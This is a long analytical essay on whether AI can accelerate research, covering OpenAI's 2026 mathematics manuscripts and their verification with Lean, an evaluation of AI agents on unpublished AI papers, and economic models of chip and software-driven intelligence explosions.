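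The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They had solved a related problem, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that they accuse OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies this and says that nobody there saw their work before publication, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

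Lean's check gave mathematicians good reason to believe the result, but few could say they understood the 166-page paper. The physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News in September that he didn't think any human had completely verified it. On October 6, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, so the mismatch probably doesn't invalidate the result. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, in which case Lean hasn't checked the one in the paper.

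OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* notes that the Clay Institute's rules require publication in an approved academic outlet before anyone can claim it.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same internal model, covering 372 problems or families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved roughly 9% of them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That is far less than the Navier–Stokes project used, though the average apparently leaves out the computing used on failed attempts.

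Some of the results astonished specialists. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is the conjecture that a certain function is never zero in a particular region. The model produced a claimed proof of this for part of the region where nobody had been able to prove it. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, who wrote: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal." Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release mattered more than the Navier–Stokes solution and called it the start of a new era.

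Most of this work has not been checked by machine. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* counted Lean code for 127 of the 372 problems, about a third. OpenAI's repository gives a figure of about 42% of the main results, perhaps because it counts them differently. By either count, checking more than half of the work depended on human readers, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long.

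Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on it. None of the three had a Lean proof. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Seventeen out of 722 is a low error rate, but it includes only the mistakes that people had noticed within a few days.

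Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the unformalized proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to name the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it hasn't published the computing time for individual problems. Sutherland told Scientific American that the single-agent claim should count as "unverified" until other people can use the model to repeat the results, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* repeats his remark.

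Opinions of the writing vary. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Melissa Lee of Monash University said a colleague couldn't understand the paper about one of his favourite problems.

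Other mathematicians object to using open problems to test AI models at all. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published an open letter that more than 8,000 colleagues have since signed. They argue that these tests can close off a line of research without producing the techniques, questions and understanding that mathematicians hoped to get from it.

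OpenAI's release of October 26 was even harder to check. In it, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which the work needed to solve a basic version of the satisfiability problem grows exponentially in the worst case. If the disproof is right, the NP-complete problems behind McDermott's theorem are easier than most specialists had assumed, though P could still differ from NP, because there are growth rates between polynomial and exponential. OpenAI also said that its model had proved part of another Millennium problem, about Yang–Mills theory in physics. It is keeping that 1,147-page proof private until a committee of five physicists is convinced it is correct.

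The personal newsletter therandomarchivist reported in *The Machines Have Done Their Homework* that by late November Anthropic and Google were also announcing new results. Anthropic's paper claimed a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, in seventy pages with about 73,000 lines of Lean code.

### The falling cost of formal proofs

Running Lean on a finished proof is cheap, but writing the proof in Lean has been expensive, especially when it relies on earlier theorems that nobody has formalized. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an Erdős problem that an OpenAI model solved earlier in 2026. The original proof took 18 pages, while the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the original proof could cite. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore warn that their benchmark may substantially underestimate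 the models' mathematical ability, since a model may find the right argument and run out of money while formalizing it.

Using human referees instead is slow. First Proof, another project that tests AI on research mathematics, needed a pool of thirty experts to grade 39 solutions to ten problems, with two or three referees per solution, and it would need referees again for the next set of models.

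AI made formal checking much faster during 2026. In May, Meta published formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks that turned out to be full of errors. In early September, Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts accepted it. By November, Anthropic said the same job took 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math then formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no single person had fully understood. Along the way, it reported 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

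This means the effort needed to check a proof isn't fixed, which matters for the argument about self-improvement. A model that can translate its own arguments into Lean gets a reliable check on its work, and future models can learn from the results. In this one field, AI has made good ideas easier both to find and to check. But the Hansen team's discovery shows that somebody still has to compare the formal proof with the one on paper. Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean at Imperial College London, complained at a meeting in late October that the AI companies were doing only one part of the job.

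### Two unpublished AI papers

AI research has nothing like Lean. Its papers typically claim that a method works or that models behave in a certain way, and readers have to decide whether the experiments support the claim, because code that runs without errors can still test the wrong thing.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which describes a way around this called a shadow evaluation. They gave agents a set budget and six days to work on the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, whose answers the agents couldn't have seen during training. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the agents' work.

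The agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They did all the engineering themselves, which would have been remarkable a couple of years earlier, but the authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Since the agents could do the engineering, their main weakness was probably in the rest of the research, such as deciding what to test and interpreting the results.

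Two papers are a very small sample, and the people who wrote them may judge a different approach to their own question strictly. More cases would be hard to find, because each requires unpublished research and authors with time to study a rival version of it. Adamczewski and Bloom, by contrast, could check hundreds of attempts automatically. AI research lacks such a check, which makes progress harder to measure as well as to achieve.

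Some AI research does have a measurable target. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, AI agents that the company reported on in August 2026, had one, and so did the agent that shortened the training of Karpathy's Nanochat. Success on such tasks shows that agents can search well once people have decided what to measure. The shadow evaluation left more of those decisions to the agents.

### Does AI research resemble mathematics?

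Dwarkesh Patel bases his case for an intelligence explosion on AI practising on problems whose answers are checked, and he argues that AI research resembles the mathematics that AI already does well. AI's progress in mathematics has been impressive. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years ago OpenAI's researchers were delighted when a model scored 55% on a test of simple word problems, compared with 60% for a group of children aged nine to 12. If AI research is similar enough to mathematics, comparable progress could take AI from helping with experiments to outperforming the best researchers in a few years.

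The opposing view is that AI research depends on choosing questions and judging results, and that neither is easy to check. In the mathematical successes, people had usually chosen the problems. Erdős posed his decades ago, and Bloom selected the best of them. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, finding the statements of crucial lemmas (the intermediate results in a proof) "is often much more difficult than proving them".

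This difference may not last. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions in its release, because the questions were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. They suspected that the model had posed them itself, and OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. A long proof also requires a model to choose many smaller questions, so solving and choosing aren't entirely separate skills. In *New Math from OpenAI*, a generally enthusiastic commentary on the release, thezvi (2026) concedes that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures or at final verification, but expects that to change soon.

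The manuscripts without Lean proofs are the better evidence for Patel's view. As far as anyone knows, nothing outside the model checked them before publication, yet mathematicians eager to find mistakes had found only a few in the first days. Summaries of the model's reasoning show it putting a lot of effort into checking its work. This suggests that training on answers a machine can check has also given the model decent judgement about arguments a machine hasn't checked. If this judgement carries over to experiments, AI research may not need an automatic checker like Lean.

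But a model can find the flaw in even an informal proof by thinking harder, whereas a new training method may need a large training run to test. One of OpenAI's own results illustrates the difference. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (grids of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps, and for very large matrices the best known exponent was about 2.37. The October release lowered it to 2.25, an improvement that the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared to Bob Beamon's long jump. According to a summary that thezvi quotes, nobody has yet found a case in which the new method is faster in practice. If it were, it could speed up AI itself, because AI systems spend most of their computing on matrix multiplication.

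AI research therefore seems to lie somewhere between mathematics and the fields where checking is very slow. Agents can already do the parts that end in a proof, a passing test or a shorter training time, and they do some of them better than experts. People disagree about how much of the work remains, and two rejected papers are too little evidence to settle that. The evidence may also be out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in the repeat run, solved none of Bloom's 68 problems when Epoch tested it, but about two months after the shadow evaluation came out, OpenAI had a model that could solve many of them.

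## Computer chips since 1971: how much harder new ideas became to find

To tell whether research gets harder as a field advances, we need a long record of how much research people did and how much progress they got from it, which two rejected papers can't provide. The chip industry has one of the best such records. Since the early 1970s, the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Chips also matter because AI runs on them. If AIs took over the work of making faster chips, each success would speed up their search for the next one.

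### Measuring research effort

As Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, report, it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of chips as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier working paper of the same name by the same four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), explains the method in detail. It starts from an equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

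Many economic models assume that research productivity is constant, which means that a fixed number of researchers produces steady percentage growth, and 18 times as many researchers produce 18 times the growth rate. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" tests whether this assumption holds for computer chips.

For the growth rate, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses a constant 35% a year, which means doubling every two years if growth compounds continuously. To estimate the number of researchers, it adds up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then divides each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of people the money could have hired at that income, although some of it paid for equipment and materials.

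By 2014 this number was 18 times as high as in 1971, but chips were improving no faster. Research productivity had therefore fallen to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, halving about every ten years.

The estimated increase in research depends on whose spending one counts, and how much of it. Intel does a lot of research on things other than transistors, and only 8% of its patents were for semiconductors by 2010, down from 75% in 1970. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each company's spending by its share of semiconductor patents, the increase was 8-fold. A broader count gave 26-fold. Counting only Intel and AMD gave 352-fold, but that mostly reflects how small they were in 1971, when Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research.

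### Other fields, and the returns to research

Research productivity also fell in nearly every other field that the economists examined. For the US economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, so the country has to double its research every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and 3.5% a year for new drugs. But research on cotton became slightly more productive by one measure, and two kinds of cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards.

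Despite the chip industry's success, its research productivity fell faster than that of the economy as a whole. This happened because research on chips also grew much faster, so the industry went through its easier ideas sooner. Fields can be compared more fairly by their returns to research, or *r*. This is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of all the research done on it so far. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21.5 times while yearly research effort doubled a little over four times. If total research grew in step with yearly effort, *r* for chips is about 5.

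Bloom and colleagues report the inverse of *r*, which is 0.2 for chips, giving an *r* of 5. Their figures imply an *r* of about 0.3 for the whole economy and between 0.1 and 0.2 for corn. With an *r* of 0.3, each doubling takes about ten times as much research as the one before, while with an *r* of 5 it takes only 15% more. So chips had the best returns of any field in the study, apart from the odd result for cotton, even though chip ideas became 18 times harder to find. Estimates of *r* for AI software are separate and much less certain.

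### What counts as one idea

Engineers added about 1.16 million times as many transistors to a chip in 2014 as in 1971. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out in a long critique, *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, that research productivity rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, and fell 18-fold only if each idea adds a fixed percentage. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the same study, similarly calls it odd to say ideas are "harder" to find when researchers are doubling the density of chips already 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues partly agree, and write that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

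This difficulty also arises with Elo ratings in chess, but it matters less here. However we define an idea, the industry spent 18 times as much effort on a doubling in 2014 as in 1971. An AI that ran on chips would gain in proportion from each doubling, so we need to know the effort per doubling.

Guzey and colleagues also question the figure of 18 itself. They start from the 8-fold estimate and halve it because chip companies now work on more kinds of semiconductor. They then divide it by four because the most talented people may have moved into software, and halve it again because older companies are more bureaucratic. By this calculation, doubling chip density would have become twice as easy. They offer this result, which they don't believe, to show how much depends on factors the study left out. The adjustment for talent is the largest and seems the weakest, because it relies on a guess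 about how far talent has fallen, and dividing by income already corrects for part of any decline.

Their criticism of the study's evidence from other fields is stronger. The study measures progress in crops by percentage growth but progress in medicine by years of life saved. Crop yields and the productivity of the US economy have grown by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages. Measured productivity is also a poor guide to invention. It fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. The chip figures are therefore much better supported than the claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere.

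### Researchers who run on their own chips

The first thought experiment about AIs that double their own speed had doublings of two years, one year, six months and so on, and so ended within four years. Ord credits this series to Solomonoff, but the model that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, actually worked out is more careful, because it includes money. In it, human researchers halve the cost of computing every four years. A steady budget then buys computers that do the work of further researchers. Let *c* be the size of the research community, counting people and machines, *x* the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the budget. Then

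d*c*/d*t* = *R* *x*  and  d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* *c*,

where Solomonoff chose the constant *A* to match the four-year halving. Cheaper computers mean more researchers, who make computers cheaper still, and both quantities reach infinity on a definite date.

The date depends on the budget. If one year's money could buy machines equal to the whole human research community at the starting price, Solomonoff gets 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51. (Solving the equations exactly gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.)

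He expected growth of at least a hundredfold before the equations stopped applying, not literally infinite growth. He also noted that computing had kept getting cheaper only because of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

Solomonoff's second equation implies that a fixed number of researchers improves computers by the same percentage every year. This assumes constant research productivity, but the productivity of chip research has fallen. We can correct for this by assuming that each doubling takes more work than the last.

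An 18-fold rise spread over 21.5 doublings comes to about 14% more effort per doubling. Suppose that AIs as able as today's chip researchers take over, and that the first doubling takes them two years. The second needs 1.14 times as much work, but the AIs now run twice as fast, so it takes 1.14 years. The next ones take 0.65, 0.37 and 0.21 years. Each takes 57% as long as the one before, and the whole series adds up to

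2 ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ 4.7 years.

So when the 18-fold fall in research productivity enters the calculation, it delays the end of the series by about eight months.

The choice between the different measures of research effort makes little difference either:

| Research spending counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Extra effort per doubling | *r* | Series ends after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 10% | 7.2 | 4.5 years |
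| Main estimate | 18-fold | 14% | 5.2 | 4.7 years |
| Broader count | 26-fold | 16% | 4.6 | 4.8 years |
| Intel and AMD only | 352-fold | 31% | 2.5 | 5.8 years |

An *r* of 1 gives steady growth, as in the earlier case. The doublings speed up when *r* is above 1 and slow down when it is below 1. Research effort would have had to rise by a factor of about three million between 1971 and 2014 for chips to have had an *r* as low as 1.

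One hidden error could be larger than those in the table. Chip engineers have always used computers to design the next chips, and those computers improved enormously over the period. The study counts what companies spent on computers but not how much more each dollar bought, so it understates how much harder the work became. If better tools made each researcher ten times as productive, the real increase in effort was 180-fold, or 27% per doubling, and the series would still end after 5.5 years.

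Ord adds that the series can have a finite total without exponential progress. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the speed of each generation of machines only needs to grow as the square of its number. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the second is four times as fast as the first and the third nine times as fast. The generations then take 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and the total never exceeds 3.3 years. If the speeds grow only as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the total has no limit.

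### Factories, experiments and physical limits

All of these calculations leave out the physical work in research. Chip engineers have to make and test a new kind of transistor before they know whether it works, which usually takes months. They then need machines and factories that can produce it by the billion, and an AI that thinks twice as fast doesn't halve the time a silicon wafer spends in a factory.

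Suppose that thinking takes up only half of the first two years, and experiments and construction the rest. AIs speed up only the thinking, and the amount of each kind of work needed grows by 14% per doubling. The first four doublings then take 2, 1.72, 1.64 and 1.68 years, and the sixth takes slightly more than two years. If thinking instead takes up 90% of the time, the doublings speed up until they take about six months each, then slow down. More laboratories and factories could prevent the slowdown, as they have for human researchers, but somebody has to pay for and build them.

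The study's figures cover only research spending, so they leave out the cost of the factories. Solomonoff's model does include the cost of computers. In his results, cutting the budget to a hundredth made the series nearly five times as long, with nothing else changed.

The length of one turn of the loop, which Ord calls the generation time, also limits how fast chips can improve. If it can't fall below some minimum, AIs can complete only a limited number of turns before any given date, so computing power never becomes infinite. A takeoff within a decade is still possible, though. If no doubling can take less than six months, the doubling times in the series above become 2, 1.14 and 0.65 years, then 0.5 years for each later doubling, and computing power grows a thousandfold in a little over seven years.

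Duplicated work slows the series too. Doubling chip density may give the company twice as many AI researchers rather than researchers who think twice as fast, and twice as many researchers usually find less than twice as much. In a check on their results, Bloom and colleagues assumed that twice the researchers produce about 68% more. The series then takes 5.8 years, or 8.2 if they produce only 41% more. The series still ends, because duplication must also have reduced what the extra human researchers achieved since 1971, so the remaining ideas are less difficult than the 18-fold figure suggests. Solomonoff expected the opposite effect, because he thought the parts of one large machine would work together much better than separate people, who have to put everything into words.

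Physical limits affect how far the series can go more than how fast it starts. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and nobody knows how many doublings remain by other means, such as stacking circuits. A thousandfold increase needs ten doublings, fewer than half as many as chips went through between 1971 and 2014. But the 14% figure is an average over those years, and the next doublings may be much harder.

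### What Thorstad, Yudkowsky and Hanson make of the record

Thorstad gives falling research productivity as one of five main reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, with chips as a prime example. He also cites drug research, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. He calls the situation in chips unsustainable, and that seems right for human researchers, because another 43 years of Moore's law at the same rate would take 324 times the research effort of 1971.

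But falling productivity is a good reason to expect slow progress only if the number of researchers can't keep up. That number couldn't keep up for long when every researcher was a person who needed twenty years of education. If the researchers are AIs running on the chips, each doubling adds 100% to research capacity and 14% to the difficulty. Thorstad's argument therefore counts against the common assumption that steady effort brings steady growth, but it doesn't show that an AI's growth would slow down. The forecasts he mentions are better evidence for a slowdown. Many experts expect Moore's law to end this decade, and most of the others think it already has. If doublings stop while research spending continues to rise, *r* for chips has fallen far below 5.

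In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that Moore's law records the progress made by human brains that didn't get faster as the chips did. He asks the reader to imagine researchers who think a million times faster, and so live through a year in 31 seconds. He thinks it would be strange to expect them to still take about a year and a half to produce the next generation of chips. The combined calculation supports him on this point, because with the same record it gives accelerating growth instead of steady growth when the researchers speed up.

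His example also shows where the calculation is weakest. If a test chip takes three months to make, these researchers would experience the wait as 250,000 years. They would surely use the time to find quicker tests, better simulations and ways to learn more from each experiment. How much time this could save depends on physics and factories, and can't be worked out from a record of human research spending.

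Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, agrees that machines could speed up growth enormously. In his own model of an economy run by software copies of human brains, output doubles in a matter of months. But he doubts that one AI could leave the rest of the world behind. He thinks progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which firms make separately and share through trade and copying. A project that improved itself would therefore depend on the others and help them advance too.

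The chip record fits Hanson's description well. The study had to count 41 companies, many of them equipment makers, and the one that later led the industry did less than a hundredth of the research in 1971. An AI at a single company could not make faster chips without most of these suppliers. Yudkowsky would reply that people divide the work among so many firms because no person can learn it all and skills are hard to pass on, while an AI could copy whatever it learned to every part of itself. That is reasonable for knowledge, but copying skills doesn't give a company factories. So Hanson seems more likely to be right about hardware. An AI company that improves only its software depends much less on others, so the chip record is a poor guide to that case.

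The record is also limited as evidence about intelligence. The number of researchers, or what companies spent on them, rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but the researchers' brains stayed much the same. The record therefore gives some idea of what more research achieves, but not of what more intelligent researchers would achieve. A chip that is twice as dense also lets the same AI think faster or run more copies of itself, without improving its judgement. AlphaZero beat a much faster chess program through better judgement.

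Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion", to distinguish it from an explosion of intelligence. He regards models of it as something of a lower bound, since AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more productive. For chips, the bound holds only if factories and experiments can keep up with the AIs.

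## Models of AI improving its own software on a fixed stock of computers

An AI company can improve its software without building a chip factory. If a better algorithm lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, the company has in effect doubled its research staff, which can then look for the next algorithm. Economists have built models of this loop to work out when it would lead to a software-only intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating even though the stock of chips stays the same.

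### The growth equation

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general:

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, so doubling *A* halves the computation needed for the same work. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The exponent λ measures losses from duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only 52% faster, because 2 to the power 0.6 is about 1.52.

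The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(−β), which falls as *A* rises. With a constant staff and a β of 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes 41% longer than the one before, so steady growth requires hiring more researchers.

If AIs do all the research on a fixed amount of compute *C*, the staff grows by itself. The number of AI researchers that the computers can run is proportional to the efficiency of the software, so *L* = *C* · *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

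d*A*/d*t* = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(1+λ−β),

and the growth rate becomes δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(λ−β). Each time efficiency doubles, the extra researchers speed up progress by a factor of 2^λ and the harder ideas slow it down by a factor of 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. This is the same *r*, the returns to research, as in the chip industry.

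Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. Like λ/β, it exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β, but the two values can be far apart. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.15, λ/β is 4 and Ord's exponent is 1.45.

### How long ten doublings take

Suppose that AIs take over the research, at first do as much of it as the people they replace, and need 12 months for the first doubling of efficiency. Let λ be 0.6 and β be 0.5, which makes *r* 1.2. After each doubling, the AIs together work 52% faster, but the next doubling takes 41% more work. Each doubling therefore takes about 7% less time than the last. The first ten doublings take about 90 months and make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

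| β | *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 | 27% less | 43 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 19% less | 56 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% less | 90 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | the same | 120 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | 32% more | 563 months |

Ninety months is not very fast by recent standards. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings in seven years. So growth with an *r* of 1.2 counts as an explosion in the model, and would eventually become one, but for its first seven years it would be no faster than the progress people have already made with growing staffs and numbers of chips.

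The starting speed matters at least as much as *r*. If the company could run enough AIs to do a hundred times as much research as its human staff, and λ stayed at 0.6, everything in the table would happen about 16 times as fast. Ten doublings would take less than six months with an *r* of 1.2, and about three years with an *r* of 0.6. A takeoff can therefore be slow even if *r* is above 1, or fast for some time even if *r* is below 1. It is a big assumption, though, that a hundredfold increase in thinkers would help this much without more computers for their experiments.

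### Published estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same years. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that each year AI became about 2.5 times as efficient and research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives an *r* of 1.07.

Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared doubling times with the growth of research inputs in various domains, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used data on computer vision. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho (2024) studied chess programs, while Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) studied language models and computer vision.

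| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | various domains | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | language models and vision | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

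Most of the central values are a little above 1, and most of the ranges include values both above and below 1. All of them are well below the *r* of about 5 for chips. On this evidence, a software-only explosion is possible, but a much stronger claim would not be justified.

The estimates also measure different things. The number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on the computing needed to run a model, but most of the earlier work measures the computing needed to train one. Tadepalli gives the most weight to the computing needed to run models. He uses a finding that the amount needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. That figure comes from a small set of open models over a year and a half.

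Another of Tadepalli's sources implies a much lower *r*. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained old models with and without particular innovations to see where the gains in training efficiency had come from. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, which leaves only about 2.6-fold for everything else. A company with a fixed stock of computers can't count on gains that appear only when it trains larger models. If only the remaining 2.6-fold counts, efficiency grew by about 9% a year and *r* is roughly 0.1. That estimate is probably too low, because the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly, though some of that fall may have come from using more compute in training.

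Research effort is just as hard to define. AI companies added computers for experiments as well as staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total number of chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If staff made up a third of research spending and compute the rest, combined research effort grew about threefold a year. Using that growth rate lowers Tadepalli's *r* from 1.07, which is above the threshold, to about 0.85, which is below it.

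### Experiments as the cost of checking

Counting computers as research effort makes sense because AI researchers mostly check ideas by running experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, a company can run only a limited number of experiments of a given size, no matter how many AIs it has proposing them. Whether this stops an explosion depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and if σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Suppose that thinking and experiments count equally at the start, and that the amount of thinking then rises a million-fold while the number of experiments stays the same. Research effort rises about 250,000-fold if σ is 2, but slightly less than doubles if σ is 0.5.

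*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out what this means for the growth equation. If σ is above 1, the old condition still holds and growth accelerates when *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, growth accelerates only if β is negative, which means ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case, a human staff of constant size could have produced an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and it conflicts with nearly all the evidence on research productivity.

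In the borderline case, where σ is exactly 1, growth accelerates if *r* times labour's share of research spending exceeds 1. If that share is one third, *r* would have to be above 3, which is true only at the top of the published ranges.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies responded to prices. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, companies should have greatly increased their compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They took staff numbers from a business database and pay from financial statements and job advertisements, and they also used the rental prices of chips.

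The first version of the estimate treats research compute itself as the input and gives a σ of 2.58, which means thinking can easily replace compute. The second treats the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models as the input. Because those models kept growing, each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though computing got cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that thinking can't replace experiments at all.

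So the same 27 observations imply that an explosion is plausible or nearly impossible, depending on what counts as an experiment. The second version better reflects what checking an idea requires, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, but its data are weaker. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research compute came from a news report that put OpenAI's at a third of training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the data can show little about what companies did when it did change. They admit that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed.

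The ratio may also be wrong for 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. An error that was the same every year would leave σ unchanged, but such a large disagreement gives little reason to think anyone knows how the ratio changed over time. Whitfill and Wu are among Cunningham's co-authors, and in the joint paper they call their earlier findings inconclusive.

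AIs might get round the shortage by learning more from small experiments. If results from models a thousandth of the size carry over to large ones, the same computers can test a thousand times as many ideas. Whitfill and Wu treat this multiple as fixed, which would make it irrelevant to whether growth accelerates. If better AIs kept raising it, the limit set by the computers would keep rising too. Better judgement would then be replacing trials, as it did in AlphaZero. However, Gundlach's results weaken this hope, because small experiments are least reliable for improvements whose benefit depends on scale.

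### Research that AI can't yet do

Another weakness of the standard equation is that it treats all research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli remarks that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation also implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

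Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, with people doing the rest. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on its tasks per unit of compute. Because the tasks complement each other, being very good at some of them can't fully make up for being slow at others.

An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit research output. With Tadepalli's main value for how far tasks can replace each other (a σ of 0.61), unlimited compute would raise research output about sixfold when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold when it can do 90%. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks, so research output can't keep growing.

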